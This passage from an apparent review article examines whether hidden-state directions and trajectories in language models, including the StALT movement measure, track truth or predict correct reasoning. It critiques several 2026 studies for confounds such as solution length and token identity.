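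The generic facts stayed stable, which is an important control. If the direction had stopped working in long texts, those facts should have moved too, so length and position can't fully explain the result. Their stability also suggests that the direction still separates true from false in general and that only the model's treatment of particular statements changed. For example, if a user and a model agree on a story in which the moon is made of cheese, a direction that follows what is true within the conversation would have to move *The moon is made of cheese* from the false side to the true side.

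Unlike the work on straightening, this study also intervened on the hidden states, and adding the same direction had very different effects on the output at different points in a conversation. A researcher who tests a steering vector only at the beginning therefore can't assume it will have the same effect later. The intervention doesn't show why the effect changes. The model could encode the property differently as the conversation goes on, or it could encode it the same way but use it differently because the earlier text has changed the task.

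### Movement as a sign of correct reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, and several groups have asked whether the movement of the hidden states reveals if a solution is correct. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, credit Vilas and co-workers with showing in 2025 that trajectories across tokens predict accuracy. Their own measure, StALT, also takes account of movement across layers. At each token *t*, it multiplies the step size in every layer *l* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

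$$s_t = \sum_{l} w_l(t)\,\|h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\|$$

StALT is the average of *s* over the solution. At each token, the layers' weights add up to 1 and increase exponentially with how much each layer changes the state. If one layer changes the state by ten units more than every other layer, that layer gets over 99% of the weight, so StALT can amount to the step size in a single layer.

In reasoning models, correct solutions had higher scores on average, especially in mathematics and science. Furuya and Tanimura report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. These are averages over their five reasoning models, three of which are Qwen3 models:

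| Test | Length of the solution | StALT | Unweighted step size | Highest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Counting tokens predicts correctness at least as well as StALT on average, because these models write shorter solutions when they are right. To check whether StALT only reflects length, Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's solutions to MATH-500 by length, and StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This is good evidence that StALT reflects more than length, but it covers one model and one test. StALT also predicts correctness better than the output probabilities do, but an analysis would have to include both to show that StALT adds anything to them.

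Token identity is a more serious problem. A hidden state changes more when a model alternates between words, numbers and symbols than when it repeats a phrase, so StALT may differ between correct and incorrect solutions because their text differs. The difference was largest near the end, where one solution may state its result while another is still going back over its steps. One could test this explanation by having a second model read the finished solutions and computing StALT from its hidden states. If these scores predicted correctness equally well, StALT would reflect the text more than the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

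Furuya and Tanimura also found that turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy. Putting part or all of a worked solution in the prompt raised accuracy but lowered StALT among correct and incorrect answers alike, and fine-tuning on the solutions had a similar effect. They conclude that StALT falls when the model has less to work out for itself. However, each of these changes alters the text the model writes, and none directly changes the movement of the hidden states, so the results don't show that the movement helps to produce a correct answer.

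Differences in the text are an even more likely explanation for the results in Ugail and Howard (2026), *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. Ugail and Howard combined two measures from brain research into an index and applied it to GPT-2 Medium. One measures how long fluctuations persist, and the other measures how much the synchrony between units varies. The index was higher when the model answered prompts that call for reasoning than when it repeated a word or wrote at a very high temperature. They ran 15 trials per condition and didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The conditions differ in prompts, temperature and the resulting words, so a high index could just reflect varied but coherent text.

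The index also fell when Ugail and Howard removed attention heads or added noise in the top four of the model's 24 layers. But they recorded the hidden states in layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. In a transformer, upper layers can affect lower ones only through the tokens the model generates, so the damage could have changed the index only by changing the text.

Similar questions arise about Anderson's comparison of model sizes. The overall movement from the first to the last hidden state was more alike across legal reasoning problems in the larger Llama model, with an alignment of 0.94, than in the smaller one, with 0.72. Anderson calls this a phase transition in how the model reasons. But the measure depends only on the two end points, so a larger model would also score higher if it always finished its legal answers with the same kind of phrase.

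*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* transplanted hidden states from written-out reasoning, but it tested individual states, not the movement between them. Researchers could test this movement by keeping the written solution fixed, making the steps between its hidden states smaller or larger, and checking whether the final answer changes more often than it does after random changes of the same size.
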